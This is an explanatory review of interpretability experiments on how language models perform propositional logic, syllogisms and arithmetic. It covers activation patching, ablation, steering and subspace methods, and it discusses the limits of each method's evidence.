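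On GSM8K, the improvement came from subtracting the vector. Højer and colleagues derived the vector by principal component analysis, which finds the line along which activations vary most but not which direction along it corresponds to better reasoning, so either adding or subtracting it could help. But part of the best result on GSM8K may be luck, because they tried strengths from −3 to 3 and accuracy varied erratically with strength.

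## Replacing activations with those from another input

Replacement, usually called activation patching, gives a neuron the value it had on a second problem with a different correct answer. This can reveal more about what the neuron's signal means than suppression, which only removes the signal. If the two problems differ in a single premise, researchers can predict how the answer should change if the neuron carries that premise.

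### Two problems that differ in one premise

Chen, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Propositional Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, use pairs such as this one:

- Original: A is True, B is False, C = (¬A or ¬B). C is
- Altered: A is True, B is True, C = (¬A or ¬B). C is

The sign ¬ means "not", so C is true if at least one of A and B is false. The right continuation is "True" for the original problem and "False" for the altered one. Both texts should have the same number of tokens, so that every position in one has a counterpart in the other. Testing a set of neurons then takes three runs:

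1. Run the model on the original problem and save its activations.
2. Run it on the altered problem and record how strongly it favours each answer.
3. Run it on the altered problem again, but overwrite the chosen neurons' activations with the saved ones. The model computes everything else as usual.

The usual measure is the lead m, the score of "True" minus the score of "False" before the softmax. To make results comparable across models and problems, researchers divide the change in the lead by the difference between the two unmodified runs:

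effect = (m_patched − m_altered) / (m_original − m_altered)

An effect of 0 means that the copied activations changed nothing, and an effect of 1 means that the model now favours "True" as strongly as it did on the original problem. Here are some invented results:

| Run | Lead of "True" | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Original problem | 3.0 | |
| Altered problem | −2.0 | |
| Altered problem, neurons from the original | 1.0 | 0.6 |
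| Original problem, neurons from the altered | 2.0 | 0.2 |

The effect in the third row is (1.0 + 2.0) / (3.0 + 2.0) = 0.6. The lead is now positive, so the answer switches to "True". But the effect doesn't directly measure accuracy. If the lead on the altered problem had been −4.0, the same shift of 3.0 would have given an effect of 0.43 and left the answer at "False".

When there are too many neurons to test one by one, researchers often use attribution patching as a fast approximation.

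### Restoring and spoiling

The third row of the table shows a restoring experiment, because the original answer returns even though the input is the altered problem. This is evidence that the neurons are sufficient for the original answer, given the rest of the model. The fourth row shows a spoiling experiment, which tests whether the neurons are necessary for that answer. Here the formula measures the shift from the original lead towards the altered one: (2.0 − 3.0) / (−2.0 − 3.0) = 0.2.

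In this example, replacing the neurons' activations restores 60% of the difference in one direction but removes only 20% of it in the other. This could happen if a second group of neurons also carried the truth value of B and either group alone were nearly enough to produce the difference.

*A Implies B*, the 2024 study of propositional logic, used four kinds of change between the original and the altered problem:

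| Change to the problem | Right answer | What the experiment can locate |
|---|---|---|
| Truth values of the facts | changes | parts that carry the facts |
| Variable in the question | changes | parts that find the relevant rule |
| "or" becomes "and" | changes | parts that respond to the connective |
| Order of the rules | stays the same | parts that find a rule by its position |

Heimersheim and Nanda recommend exploring a model with small changes to the input, since these narrow down what each component tracks. To confirm a hypothesis, they recommend varying everything it covers, then corrupting the activations of all components outside the proposed set. If the set is complete, the model should still give the right answer.

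A language model processes tokens from left to right, so its activations are identical in both runs up to the first token that differs, and copying them from one run to the other has no effect. Chen and colleagues observed this when they put the formula before the facts. Restoring activations at the formula's tokens changed nothing, although the model can't solve the problem without the formula.

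### Propositional logic in Mistral and Gemma

A typical problem in *A Implies B* has the rules "A or B implies C" and "D implies E". The facts are that A is true, B is false and D is true, and the model must give the truth value of C. After seeing a few worked examples, the model writes a short proof that starts with the relevant fact, "A is true". The experimenters measured only the first token, the letter A, because the model must find the right rule and fact before it can choose that letter.

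On problems with "or", Mistral-7B got about 70% of the proofs right and Gemma-2-9B got about 83%. Gemma-2-27B got 86% right on the full set with "or" and "and".

To find the components involved, the experimenters changed the question from C to E, which changed the correct first letter from A to D. They then reran the original question, each time replacing one component's output with its output from the changed question. A few attention heads had large effects. The feed-forward blocks mostly had effects below 0.1, except for the first, which earlier research had described as a further step in encoding the tokens. The experimenters tested whole blocks and attention heads but no individual neurons.

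The experimenters sorted the important heads into four groups, which locate the relevant rule, move information about it to the end of the prompt, find the relevant fact, and select the letter. The 13 heads in Gemma-2-9B that preserved 94% of the model's preference belong to these groups. The corresponding heads in Mistral preserved 98%, and when the experimenters also fixed any one of the four groups, the preference reversed.

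In these tests of sufficiency, all the feed-forward blocks ran freely, so the heads are sufficient only in combination with those blocks. The original and altered prompts were also identical until the question, so the test can't detect components that process the rules and facts before that point. A feed-forward block could be important there and still have a measured effect of zero.

The choice of letters also limited the test, because a model that found the right rule but then picked A or B without checking the facts would still prefer A to D. A separate experiment addressed this by swapping the truth values of A and B, so that the right letter changed from A to B. In Mistral, replacing the signals that help determine which fact one group of four heads attends to moved the model's preference 34% of the way towards B, much further than replacing the same signals for any other group. These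 heads therefore respond to which of the two facts is true, as the model must to apply "or" correctly.

The experimenters also used path patching, in which a replaced activation reaches only one chosen later component. In Gemma-2-9B, the heads that find the fact mostly influence the answer through the heads that select the letter, while in Gemma-2-27B, several of the fact-finding heads influence the answer directly. Suppressing only the letter-selecting heads might therefore do less damage in the larger model.

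### Eleven rules and four newer models

Chen and colleagues extended this research to 11 rules of propositional logic, with problems that take one or two steps. They tested Qwen3-8B, Qwen3-14B, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. They used only pairs in which the model solved both problems, so the results describe successful reasoning. This kept about 75% of the pairs for the Qwen models but only 35% to 40% for the other two.

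When the facts came first, restoring the residual stream at one token position and layer at a time had the largest effects at the truth values in early layers, at the end of the formula in middle layers and at the end of the question in late layers. This order was the same in all four models. On harder rules, restoring the truth values still had a noticeable effect in late layers, and the correlation between difficulty and effect averaged 0.45. The models may have to return to the premises when they can't condense them in one pass.

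Chen and colleagues also suppressed groups of attention heads by setting their outputs to an average. In Qwen3-14B, suppressing 64 heads that retrieve facts reduced the right answer's lead in probability by 0.74, while suppressing random heads increased it by 0.04. The results were less clear in the other model families. In Mistral, suppressing random heads also hurt performance considerably. In Llama, suppressing any of several groups lowered accuracy from 60.2% to about 55.2%, which would be expected if the model had started giving the same answer to every problem.

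Chen and colleagues suppressed whole feed-forward blocks and showed at which layers these blocks matter. They did not test individual neurons, and they acknowledge that what the blocks compute remains largely unknown.

Their models also had to answer immediately, without writing out any reasoning. *Matching Object or Relation?* (2026) studied abstract reasoning in models that process both images and text. It found that zeroing three attention heads in Gemma-4-26B reduced the accuracy of its direct answers to chance, but accuracy returned to 100% when the model reasoned in writing first. A component that a model needs to answer immediately can therefore be unnecessary when the model writes out its reasoning.

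### Neurons that respond to numerical patterns

Patching of individual feed-forward neurons has gone furthest in arithmetic. Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, studied four models, mainly Llama3-8B, on prompts such as "226 − 68 =". They replaced one neuron's activation at a time with its value from another prompt, such as "21 + 17 =". With r for the right answer and r′ for the other prompt's answer, they scored the change as

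effect = ½ × [(P*(r′) − P(r′)) / P(r′) + (P(r) − P*(r)) / P*(r)]

Here P is the probability before the replacement and P* the probability after it. The score has no upper limit. If P(r′) rises from 0.00001 to 0.01 while P(r) falls only from 0.80 to 0.79, the effect is about 500, although the model still gives the right answer. A few such prompts could dominate a neuron's average, so the ranking of neurons needs an independent check.

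Nikankin and colleagues ran a retention test. They kept the 200 highest-ranked neurons in each middle and late layer, about 1.5% of the total, and set the others in those layers to their average activations. They also suppressed the attention heads and blocks that they had found unimportant. The model still computed the answers well, so these neurons are close to sufficient given the remaining components. However, the main measure was the right answer's score divided by the highest score of any answer, which can be high even when the model is wrong. If the right answer scores 19 and a wrong one scores 20, the ratio is 0.95.

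Many of the selected neurons respond to a simple numerical pattern. Neuron 12439 in layer 24, for example, is highly active when the result of a subtraction is between 150 and 180, and it raises the scores of numbers in that range. Other neurons respond to other patterns, such as the first number being even. Nikankin and colleagues call these patterns heuristics, and they matched 91% of the selected neurons to at least one.

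Several heuristics together can identify an answer that none of them identifies alone. Suppose one neuron promotes results from 150 to 180, a second promotes results from 140 to 165, and a third promotes results that end in 8. The only result that all three promote is 158, the correct answer to 226 − 68.

Because of this redundancy, the model can often solve a problem without one of the heuristics that apply to it. Zeroing all the neurons for one heuristic lowered accuracy on matching problems by an average of 29%, from 95%. Zeroing neurons from several heuristics that applied to the same problem lowered accuracy much more than zeroing the same number of neurons from heuristics that didn't apply. In Pythia-6.9B, zeroing 25 neurons per layer from applicable heuristics brought accuracy close to zero, so the neurons are necessary as a group.

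### Steering a sum to a chosen wrong answer

Du, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Grained Manipulation of Arithmetic Neurons*, tried to make a model give a particular wrong answer. They first used patching to select 320 neurons in Llama3-8B. Zeroing these neurons lowered accuracy on addition from 92.0% to 0.3%, while zeroing 320 others chosen at random left it at 92.1%, averaged over three random draws.

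They then trained a small classifier to predict the digits of the sum from the 320 activations, and used its weights to rank the neurons for each digit. To turn 120 + 16 = 136 into 137, they zeroed the top 50 neurons for results ending in 6 and set the top 50 for results ending in 7 to their average values on sums that end in 7. Standard patching would instead copy the values from a single problem.

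| Model and task | Neurons per digit | Digit changed | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B, addition | 50 | ones | 81.4% |
| Llama3-8B, addition | 50 | tens | 68.1% |
| Llama3-8B, addition | 100 | hundreds | 39.0% |
| Llama3-8B, subtraction | 150 | ones | 61.4% |
| Llama3.2-3B, addition | 50 | ones | 49.4% |

Steering the ones digit worked far better than chance in both models. A random wrong last digit would match the chosen one about 11% of the time, while steering succeeded 43.3% of the time on average in Llama3-70B. Success varied widely between pairs of digits. In Llama3-8B, changing a final 8 to a 7 succeeded 99.9% of the time, but changing a 9 to a 4 succeeded 21.9% of the time. Digits that were far apart were generally harder to exchange.

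The intervention also corrected 213 of 388 sums with a wrong ones digit. Since the researcher has to supply the right digit, this tests what the neurons do but is not a way to improve the model's arithmetic.

Du and colleagues measure whether the new answer has the chosen digit. *Modular Arithmetic* (2025) uses a stricter test that also checks whether the other digits stay the same. Suppose the model is solving a sum with the answer 136, and the replacement activations come from a sum with the answer 247. Replacing activations in the neurons for the ones digit should give 137, in those for the tens digit 146, and in those for the hundreds digit 236. In each case, the probability of the expected number rose substantially, while the probability of numbers that combined several digits from the second sum rose little.

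### Why a predicted answer is stronger evidence

If zeroing 320 neurons lowers accuracy to 0.3%, the model might have lost its ability to add, or it might no longer produce a usable number. General damage is a poor explanation when replacing the activations of a few neurons changes the answer from 136 to 137, because it gives no reason to expect 137 rather than 139 or no answer at all. The researcher predicts the new answer from a hypothesis about what the neurons represent, and a wrong hypothesis would usually lead to a wrong prediction.

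Neurons that promote numbers ending in 7 could just be passing on a digit that earlier components have already computed. Nikankin and colleagues have some evidence against this for Llama3-8B. A classifier could read the answer at the last token position only from layer 16 onwards, and the important components in those layers were all feed-forward blocks. The neurons in these blocks therefore probably help produce the answer, although earlier layers supply the numbers and perhaps some partial results.

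Most logic tests make such predictions less informative because they allow only two answers. If the right answer is "valid", the only possible error is "invalid", so the error doesn't show whether the replaced neurons carry a premise or just make the model more likely to write "invalid". Showing that the same neurons can change the answer in both directions rules out a constant bias, but neurons that only control which answer the model writes could also produce this result.

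### An equivalent test for logic

A better test would use several possible answers and replace an intermediate conclusion. Consider two problems with invented words, each asking for Hannah's colour:

- Problem 1: Hannah is a blint. Blints are snicks. Snicks are red and cumps are blue.
- Problem 2: Hannah is a blint. Blints are cumps. Snicks are green and cumps are yellow.

The right answers are red and yellow. A researcher copies some neurons' activations from problem 2 into problem 1, at the last token position. The new answer depends on what they carry:

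| Information in the copied neurons | Predicted answer to problem 1 |
|---|---|
| Nothing relevant | red |
| The conclusion that Hannah is a cump | blue |
| The final answer | yellow |

Blue is the informative result because it is the wrong answer to both problems, so the model can't get it by copying either final answer. It has to combine the conclusion from problem 2 with the rule about cumps in problem 1. Replacing the activations of an equal number of random neurons should not produce blue, and replacing those of the selected neurons should also work with new words and colours. *From Approximation to Emergence* gives a similar standard for strong evidence about a circuit: restoring the circuit brings the behaviour back, suppressing it destroys the behaviour, a simpler replacement preserves the behaviour, and the effect carries over to new examples.

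No published study seems to have tested whether replacing feed-forward neurons' activations with those from another input makes a model give a predicted answer to a logic problem. Han and colleagues replaced neurons' activations on logic problems, but they measured accuracy instead. Other researchers have replaced whole residual-stream activations on syllogisms.

*Punctuation and Predicates in Language Models* (2025) reports experiments on conditionals and on statements about all members of a group, using GPT-2, DeepSeek and Gemma models. The experimenters replaced a layer's activations for one part of a sentence with those from different text, and counted a success if the model answered as though that text had been in the prompt. They had expected early layers to collect information and later layers to apply the rule. Instead, the consequent of a conditional was already fixed after about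 the first five layers. However, the experiment replaces the activations of whole layers rather than selected neurons. A model might also give the expected answer by copying the consequent without checking whether the antecedent holds.

Another design uses two prompts with the same right answer. In *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?* (2026), the prompts list the same two pairs in opposite orders, such as "fox, red, owl, blue" and "owl, blue, fox, red". The fox is red in both, but if an attention head encodes only that the fox is in the first pair, copying its output into the second prompt should make the model answer "blue". Two heads in the first layer produced most of this effect. *A Implies B* applied this design to logic by reversing the order of the rules. In Gemma-2-9B, replacing the signals that help the rule-locating heads find a rule shifted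 the model's preference towards the letter for the wrong rule, as predicted.

In *A Implies B*, the clearest case of an intervention producing a predicted answer on logic problems comes from a tiny model with three attention layers, trained only on these problems. When the question concerned the simple rule "D implies E", subtracting one fixed vector from the second layer's output made the model consistently give the correct first letter for the "or" rule instead. Adding the vector when the question concerned the "or" rule redirected the model's attention but failed to produce the simple rule's letter in over 90% of cases. The model has no feed-forward blocks, so we can't tell from this result whether neurons in a full language model play a similar role.

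## Evidence from attention heads and activation directions

Most of the experiments so far change individual neurons, which may be the wrong unit for studying logical reasoning. One neuron can respond to several features of a text, and a model can represent one feature as a pattern across many neurons. Researchers call such a pattern a direction because the neurons' activation values together define a point in a high-dimensional space, and a change in the feature moves that point along a line. Much of the most direct evidence on logical reasoning comes from experiments on directions and attention heads.

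### Neurons and directions

Suppose the sum of two neurons' activations shows whether the second premise of a conditional argument contains a negation, and the difference between them shows whether that premise concerns the consequent.

| Intervention | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Negation (sum) | Consequent (difference) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 1 | 4 | 2 |
| Suppress neuron 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | −1 |
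| Suppress neuron 2 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Suppress the direction of the sum | 1 | −1 | 0 | 2 |

Suppressing either neuron distorts both features. Suppressing the direction subtracts 2 from each neuron's activation, which removes the negation feature and leaves the other feature unchanged. A researcher who tested only single neurons might wrongly conclude that the model doesn't represent the two features separately.

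The residual stream has directions too. If u is a vector of length one, the strength of that direction at one token position is

u · h = u · (token vector) + u · (attention outputs) + a_1 (u · v_1) + a_2 (u · v_2) + …

where the a's and v's are the activation values and output vectors of all the neurons in earlier layers. Thousands of neurons can each add a little to the same direction, so the direction may matter a great deal although no single neuron does. But changing the total doesn't show which neurons or heads supplied it.

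### The minimal viable subspace

In September 2026, Kean and Boix-Adsera searched for the smallest set of activation directions that still lets a model judge whether conditional arguments are valid. They call the space of all combinations of these directions a minimal viable subspace. They tested Qwen3-8B and Gemma-4-12B, which had to answer immediately with 1 for "valid" or 2 for "invalid".

At one layer, they replace the residual stream h at every token position with

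h_retained = μ + U Uᵀ (h − μ)

Here μ is the average activation over unrelated text, and U is a matrix whose k columns are orthogonal directions. Multiplying h − μ by Uᵀ gives one number for each direction. Multiplying these k numbers by U turns them back into a full-length vector, without the variation in all other directions. With k = 2 in Qwen3-8B, the activation that later layers receive at each position is determined by two numbers instead of the usual 4,096.

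To find U, Kean and Boix-Adsera compare the intact model's next-token probabilities p at the end of the prompt with the probabilities q under retention, and minimise

loss = average over prompts of Σ p(token) × log(p(token) / q(token))

The sum runs over the whole vocabulary and is zero when the two sets of probabilities agree. The search uses the intact model's answers as its target, so it doesn't require the correct answers.

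The search sometimes fails. In layers 6 to 14 of Qwen3-8B, the loss stalled near 0.69 (ln 2), its value when the intact model is certain and the modified one is split evenly between two answers. At layer 6, the loss fell from 0.67 to 0.0034 once the researchers forced U to include two coordinates with unusually large activations. So a failed search doesn't prove that no small subspace exists, and the smallest one found may not be the smallest possible.

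The number of directions needed fell with depth. Kean and Boix-Adsera concentrate on a two-dimensional subspace at layer 22 of Qwen's 36 layers and a one-dimensional subspace at layer 21 of Gemma's 48. To ablate the same subspace, they keep everything except those directions:

h_ablated = μ + (I − U Uᵀ)(h − μ)

where I is the identity matrix, which leaves a vector unchanged. They did not train U again for this purpose.

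Across the two models, ablation lowered average accuracy on new syllogisms from 99% to 51%, while retention kept it at 99%. For both sentence patterns that the search had never used and syllogisms with invented words, average accuracy fell from 97% to 50% or 51% under ablation and was 96% under retention.

The other tasks showed the opposite pattern. Ablation barely changed accuracy on factual questions, word recall, naming ink colours and one-digit multiplication, but retention reduced it to chance or below. Predictions on ordinary text also changed little under ablation and a great deal under retention. General damage to the model therefore can't explain the loss of accuracy on syllogisms.

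### A verdict or an inference

Kean and Boix-Adsera conclude that the mechanism they found is "both necessary and sufficient for logical inference". The accuracies on one-step conditional arguments meet both definitions. But the projection begins only at layer 21 or 22, and the earlier layers run on full activations. If those layers have already computed whether the argument is valid, the subspace may only carry that result to the output.

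This is the most likely interpretation for Qwen. Linear probes could detect validity almost perfectly from the activations by layer 21, one layer before the intervention. The two retained numbers are easily enough to encode a yes-or-no verdict, and they separate valid from invalid arguments along a straight line.

Gemma is less clear. Its probes became nearly perfect only at layer 24, and its activations in the subspace form clusters that match the argument forms. The form of an argument is not yet a verdict:

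| | Second premise concerns the antecedent | Second premise concerns the consequent |
|---|---|---|
| It affirms | valid | invalid |
| It denies | invalid | valid |

Neither feature alone predicts validity, nor does any weighted sum of the two. If Gemma's subspace encodes the form, later layers must still combine the two features, so part of the inference would happen after layer 21.

Unlike the probes, ablation indicates that Qwen's later layers rely on the information in the subspace. After the subspace was removed, the model still had more than a third of its layers to run and information about the premises in the other 4,094 dimensions, but it did not recompute the answer.

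In the last layer tested in Qwen, the subspace simply carried the answer labels, as the comparison with A and B labels showed. At layer 22, however, ablation did not impair performance on factual questions that used the labels 1 and 2, which is good evidence against this explanation for the intermediate layers. The results with invented words are evidence against a second explanation, that the subspace carries the plausibility of the conclusion.

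Neither control rules out a third possibility, that the subspace represents a general judgement of "correct" or "incorrect", which a model could use for facts as well as for arguments. In most of the control tasks, the model chooses between two options, such as two words or two colours. PrOntoQA is the only control task in which it judges whether a statement is true, and ablation lowered accuracy there as well.

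There is some evidence that models mix these judgements. Bertolazzi, Pezzelle and Bernardi (2025), in *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility*, computed a direction for each concept from the model's own answers:

v_validity = mean activation before "valid" − mean activation before "invalid"

They built v_plausibility in the same way from single statements that the model called true or false. In late layers of Qwen2.5-32B, adding or subtracting either vector reversed nearly all judgements of the corresponding property. The two vectors also had similar directions, with an average cosine similarity (1 for the same direction, 0 for a right angle) between 0.53 and 0.64 in Qwen2.5-32B and Qwen3-14B, compared with 0.10 to 0.13 between validity and a direction for "is a broader term than". Adding the plausibility vector could change a judgement of "invalid" to "valid".

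The overlap between the validity and plausibility directions is consistent with the models' errors. When answering immediately, Qwen2.5-32B recognised every valid syllogism with a plausible conclusion but only 61% of those with an implausible one. Bertolazzi and colleagues also found that this bias was stronger in models where the two directions were more alike. To test whether the minimal viable subspace is specific to logic, researchers could ablate it while the model labels factual statements as true (1) or false (2).

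On PrOntoQA, retention also harmed performance, which further limits the claim. A subspace that is enough for one conditional is not enough for a chain of them, at least when the model must pick the relevant premises from a longer list. The average over factual questions could also hide some damage to logic. It covers 59 sources, three of which test logic, so if accuracy on those three fell from 80% to 50%, the average would fall by only 1.5 points.

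Kean and Boix-Adsera also report only half of a double dissociation. They ablate a logic subspace and find other abilities intact, but they don't ablate a subspace trained on another task, such as word recall, and then test logic. Such a subspace would also be a stricter control than random directions, since removing two random dimensions out of 4,096 would probably have no effect.

### Directions that work for the wrong reason

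A model has a fixed number of neurons but infinitely many activation directions, so a search can find a direction that controls the answer even though the model doesn't normally use it to compute that answer. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) calls this an interpretability illusion and demonstrates it with three hidden neurons.

Take a network of this kind whose input x is 4 for valid arguments and −4 for invalid ones. Neuron 1 copies x but has no connection to the output. Neuron 2 is always 0, although the output would count it twice. Neuron 3 copies x and does the real work, so that

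output = 2 × neuron 2 + neuron 3

Now consider the direction in which neurons 1 and 2 rise together, and intervene on a valid argument:

| Intervention | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Neuron 3 | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| Retain only the direction | 2 | 2 | 0 | 4 |
| Ablate the direction | 2 | −2 | 4 | 0 |
| Replace it with its value from an invalid argument | 0 | −4 | 4 | −4 |

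Retaining the direction preserves the output, ablating it removes the output, and replacing it reverses the output, although in normal runs the whole signal passes through neuron 3. The direction passes all these tests because it combines neuron 1, which carries the information, with neuron 2, which is usually inactive but connects to the output.

The minimal viable subspace could be such a direction, because the search would reach zero loss either way. Selective damage to performance on syllogisms doesn't rule this out. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* recommends removing the part of the direction that has no influence on the output and repeating the intervention with the rest. In the example, only neuron 2 would remain, and replacing its 0 with another 0 would change nothing. This check would considerably strengthen Kean and Boix-Adsera's case, but they don't report it.

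How often the illusion occurs in practice is uncertain. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, mention one published case in which researchers disagree about whether a dormant pathway explains the result. They study a related problem, in which replacing one learned direction often changes the output more than replacing the whole activation vector does. In Qwen2.5-0.5B, replacing a direction trained on film reviews moved the model's preference about three times as far as swapping the entire input did. The effects of perpendicular parts of a vector approximately add up to the effect of the whole, so the rest of the vector must have moved the preference in the opposite direction, about twice as far as the full swap did.

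Tanyel and Ayvaz attribute most of the excess to training objectives that keep rewarding a larger effect. Changing only the objective, to target the effect the network normally produces, removed most of the excess. The minimal viable subspace should be less prone to this problem, because its loss is lowest when the modified model matches the intact one and rises if the effect is too large.

### Attention heads in written deduction

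Experiments on attention heads show more about the steps of a deduction. In *Revealing Algorithmic Deductive Circuits*, Nguyen and colleagues gave models problems with rules such as "If K then U" and had them write each step in a fixed symbolic format. The model lists the known facts, picks one or two, names a rule and adds the resulting fact to the list. Most tokens in this format are predictable, and the uncertain ones mainly involve which fact to use, whether to use a second one, and which rule to apply.

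For each choice, they built pairs of prompts that differ in a fact or rule, which changes the correct token. They then used activation patching to measure how much restoring one head's output raised the probability of the original token. Restoring the output at the altered fact or rule identifies heads that read it, and restoring it just before the choice identifies heads that help make the decision. The reading heads were concentrated in earlier layers than the deciding heads. For the choice of rule in Llama-3.1-8B, restoring a single head's output raised the original token's probability by over 30 percentage points.

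Nguyen and colleagues then zeroed the five highest-scoring heads of each type, or eight in Phi-4. There are two types for each of three choices, so they zeroed at most 30 heads in Llama and Qwen, about 3% of the total. On the synthetic problems, the share of correct steps fell to nearly zero in all four models, from about 65% in Qwen3-8B and 50% in Llama-3.1-8B. Zeroing a random 3% of heads did much less damage, less even than zeroing a third of the selected heads.

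The trend was the same on PrOntoQA and ProofWriter, with Phi-4 dropping slightly below chance on both. The selected heads are therefore necessary for these models to deduce in this format, but the format itself may be part of the reason. The synthetic problems and both benchmarks used the same symbolic notation, so all three would require heads that copy a rule label or maintain the list of facts, whether or not those heads contribute to logical reasoning in ordinary prose.

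The heads are not specific to logic either. On MMLU, zeroing the heads for one choice hurt performance about as much as zeroing random heads, but zeroing all three groups together hurt it substantially more than zeroing the same proportion of heads at random. The paper describes the loss on MMLU as slight in its introduction, but suggests in its results section that general knowledge questions also recruit these heads. This is plausible, since answering almost any question requires finding the relevant part of the text.

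Tulchinskii and colleagues selected heads differently and found much weaker effects. For each head, they calculated the dot product of the query vector for the token "true" or "false" and the key vector for the end of the statement, which measures how strongly the two match. They kept the heads where this product best predicted the right answer. Some of these heads predicted validity better than the model's output did.

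Yet the model hardly depended on these heads. On one-step problems in Llama-3.1-8B, zeroing the 20 best heads lowered accuracy from 86.3% to 79.1%, while zeroing 20 random heads lowered it to 81.3% on average, with a spread of 4.3 points. On one-step problems that use all six rules of inference, zeroing the ten best heads raised accuracy from 60.2% to 63.8%. The two experiments differ in more than how the heads were selected, because here the model answered immediately, without writing out its steps. Still, the contrast fits a known weakness of probes, which is that a component can contain the right answer without contributing much to it.

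### Strengthening the link to a rule

If a model fails because it loses track of which rule is which, changing its attention might help. This is the idea behind Attention-Aware Intervention, the method with which Nguyen and colleagues raised accuracy on deduction benchmarks by up to three points. An attention head gives every pair of tokens a score and converts the scores into weights with the softmax function. Before that conversion, the method adds

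- c × median(S) + b to the score between a label such as "Rule8" and the text of rule 8
- minus infinity to the score between that label and the text of any other rule

S is the set of all scores in that head, and c and b are settings. A score of minus infinity becomes a weight of zero, so the label no longer receives text from the wrong rule. With the standard settings (c = 1, b = 0), the first addition strengthens a link only in heads whose median score is positive.

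The method selects heads in which many strong attention links run diagonally. This pattern occurs when tokens attend to themselves or when the head copies a whole phrase.

Nguyen and colleagues repeated the test with a shorter version of the symbolic prompt:

| Benchmark | Qwen3-32B | OLMo-2 32B | Phi-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProofWriter | 74.0% → 74.8% | 55.2% → 56.0% | 66.0% → 67.0% |
| PrOntoQA | 91.2% → 95.2% | 73.6% → 72.8% | 97.0% → 97.8% |
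| Logical deduction | 74.7% → 75.3% | 45.0% → 46.0% | 79.3% → 80.0% |
| FOLIO | 70.6% → 75.0% | 52.9% → 53.9% | 64.2% → 64.7% |
| GSM8K (mathematics) | 91.8% → 92.3% | 82.9% → 83.0% | 87.4% → 87.6% |

Accuracy rose in 14 of the 15 cases, but by more than one point in only two, where Qwen solved 20 more of the 500 PrOntoQA problems and nine more of the 204 FOLIO problems. The wording of the prompt had a larger effect. With the longer prompt and no intervention, Qwen scored 88.0% on logical deduction, over 13 points higher than with the short one. Losing track of the rules is apparently a real but minor source of error. On ProofWriter, where Phi-4 gained nothing with the longer prompt, many of the remaining errors came from choosing the wrong rule or incorrectly comparing the question with the derived facts.

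### Steering towards abstract syllogisms

Maraia, Valentino and colleagues (2026) report far larger gains in *Abstract Activation Spaces for Content-Invariant Reasoning in Large Language Models*. They wanted models to judge a syllogism by its form even when the conclusion is absurd. For example, it is valid to argue that everything with fins lives in the desert, dolphins have fins, and therefore dolphins live in the desert. Each syllogism in their data is paired with an abstract version that uses letters in place of the content words.

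For each of five or six layers, they trained a small network, an Abstractor, to take the activation at the last token of an ordinary syllogism and predict an activation typical of abstract ones. The model then processes the syllogism a second time, while the software mixes the prediction â into the residual stream:

a_new = (1 − α_t) a + α_t â

The weight α_t grows from zero at the beginning of the syllogism to its maximum at the last token. The best maximum was roughly 0.4 to 0.6.

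Maraia and colleagues mainly report a bias-penalised score:

score = accuracy × (1 − gap)

The gap is the difference in accuracy between syllogisms whose validity agrees with the plausibility of the conclusion and syllogisms where the two conflict. A model that gets 95% of the first kind and 65% of the second right has an accuracy of 80% but a score of 56. A model that guesses has no gap and scores 50. A biased model can therefore score lower than one that guesses, even if it is more accurate, and its score can rise by more than its accuracy. In the paper, Qwen2.5-7B gains 43 points in score and 15 points in accuracy.

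The table shows the English results. The last column is the accuracy on abstract syllogisms multiplied by the ratio the paper reports between the two.

| Model | Score before | Score after | Accuracy on abstract syllogisms, unsteered | Accuracy on ordinary syllogisms, steered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 50.8 | 95.4 | 83% | about 96% |
| Qwen3-14B | 72.3 | 97.8 | 90% | about 98% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 51.8 | 98.0 | 84% | about 98% |
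| Gemma-3-12B | 79.4 | 97.0 | 94% | about 98% |
| Mistral-7B | 30.2 | 96.1 | 85% | about 97% |
| Ministral-14B | 63.9 | 97.6 | 85% | about 98% |

In all six models, steering raised accuracy above the level the model reaches on abstract syllogisms, which is more than we would expect if it only removed distracting content. Maraia and colleagues attribute this to less noisy activations, but a simpler explanation is their training method. The target for each ordinary syllogism was an abstract syllogism that had the same validity and that the model had judged correctly. The loss also pushed the prediction away from an abstract syllogism with the opposite validity. An Abstractor can therefore learn to classify arguments as valid or invalid and insert an activation that leads to the right answer.

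Another of their experiments supports this explanation. They trained separate Abstractors for valid and invalid syllogisms and used the true label to choose between them. That choice determines the answer, so the model need not infer anything. Accuracy was close to 100% when they trained in English and tested in six other languages.

In the unmodified models, a separately trained classifier could determine validity from the English activations with about 95% accuracy, but Qwen2.5-7B's own accuracy was about 81% before steering raised it. The middle layers apparently contained the information, but the models' answers sometimes followed the plausibility of the conclusion instead.

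Abstractors trained only on English also worked in other languages, so they can't be relying on English words alone. The average score rose from 47.8 to 85.6 in six languages, including Russian and Chinese, and from 52.0 to 68.4 in Bengali, Swahili and Telugu. However, all the syllogisms come from the same 24 logical forms, so the transfer doesn't extend to unfamiliar kinds of argument. Steering also lowered accuracy more on factual questions than on questions about algebra and formal logic.

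### From directions back to neurons

The subspace experiment is a stricter test of sufficiency than keeping only some neurons in a feed-forward block. It replaces the residual stream at every position of one layer, so no information can bypass the intervention. Tanyel and Ayvaz call such a site a complete cut. When researchers keep only some neurons, information from earlier layers can still bypass the feed-forward block through the residual stream.

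The measured effects also differ greatly. Setting the neurons that Han and colleagues selected for formal reasoning to zero or to their averages lowered accuracy by six to eight points, while setting one or two directions to their averages reduced accuracy on syllogisms to chance. This difference doesn't show that directions are always more important, because the neuron experiment covered arithmetic, code and logic together and tested each set on tasks other than the one used to select it, while the subspace experiment used only short conditional arguments and a single prompt. The subspace experiment is more informative about logic because it has separate results for the logic task and includes a retention test. Only the head experiments distinguish the parts that read a rule from the parts that choose one.

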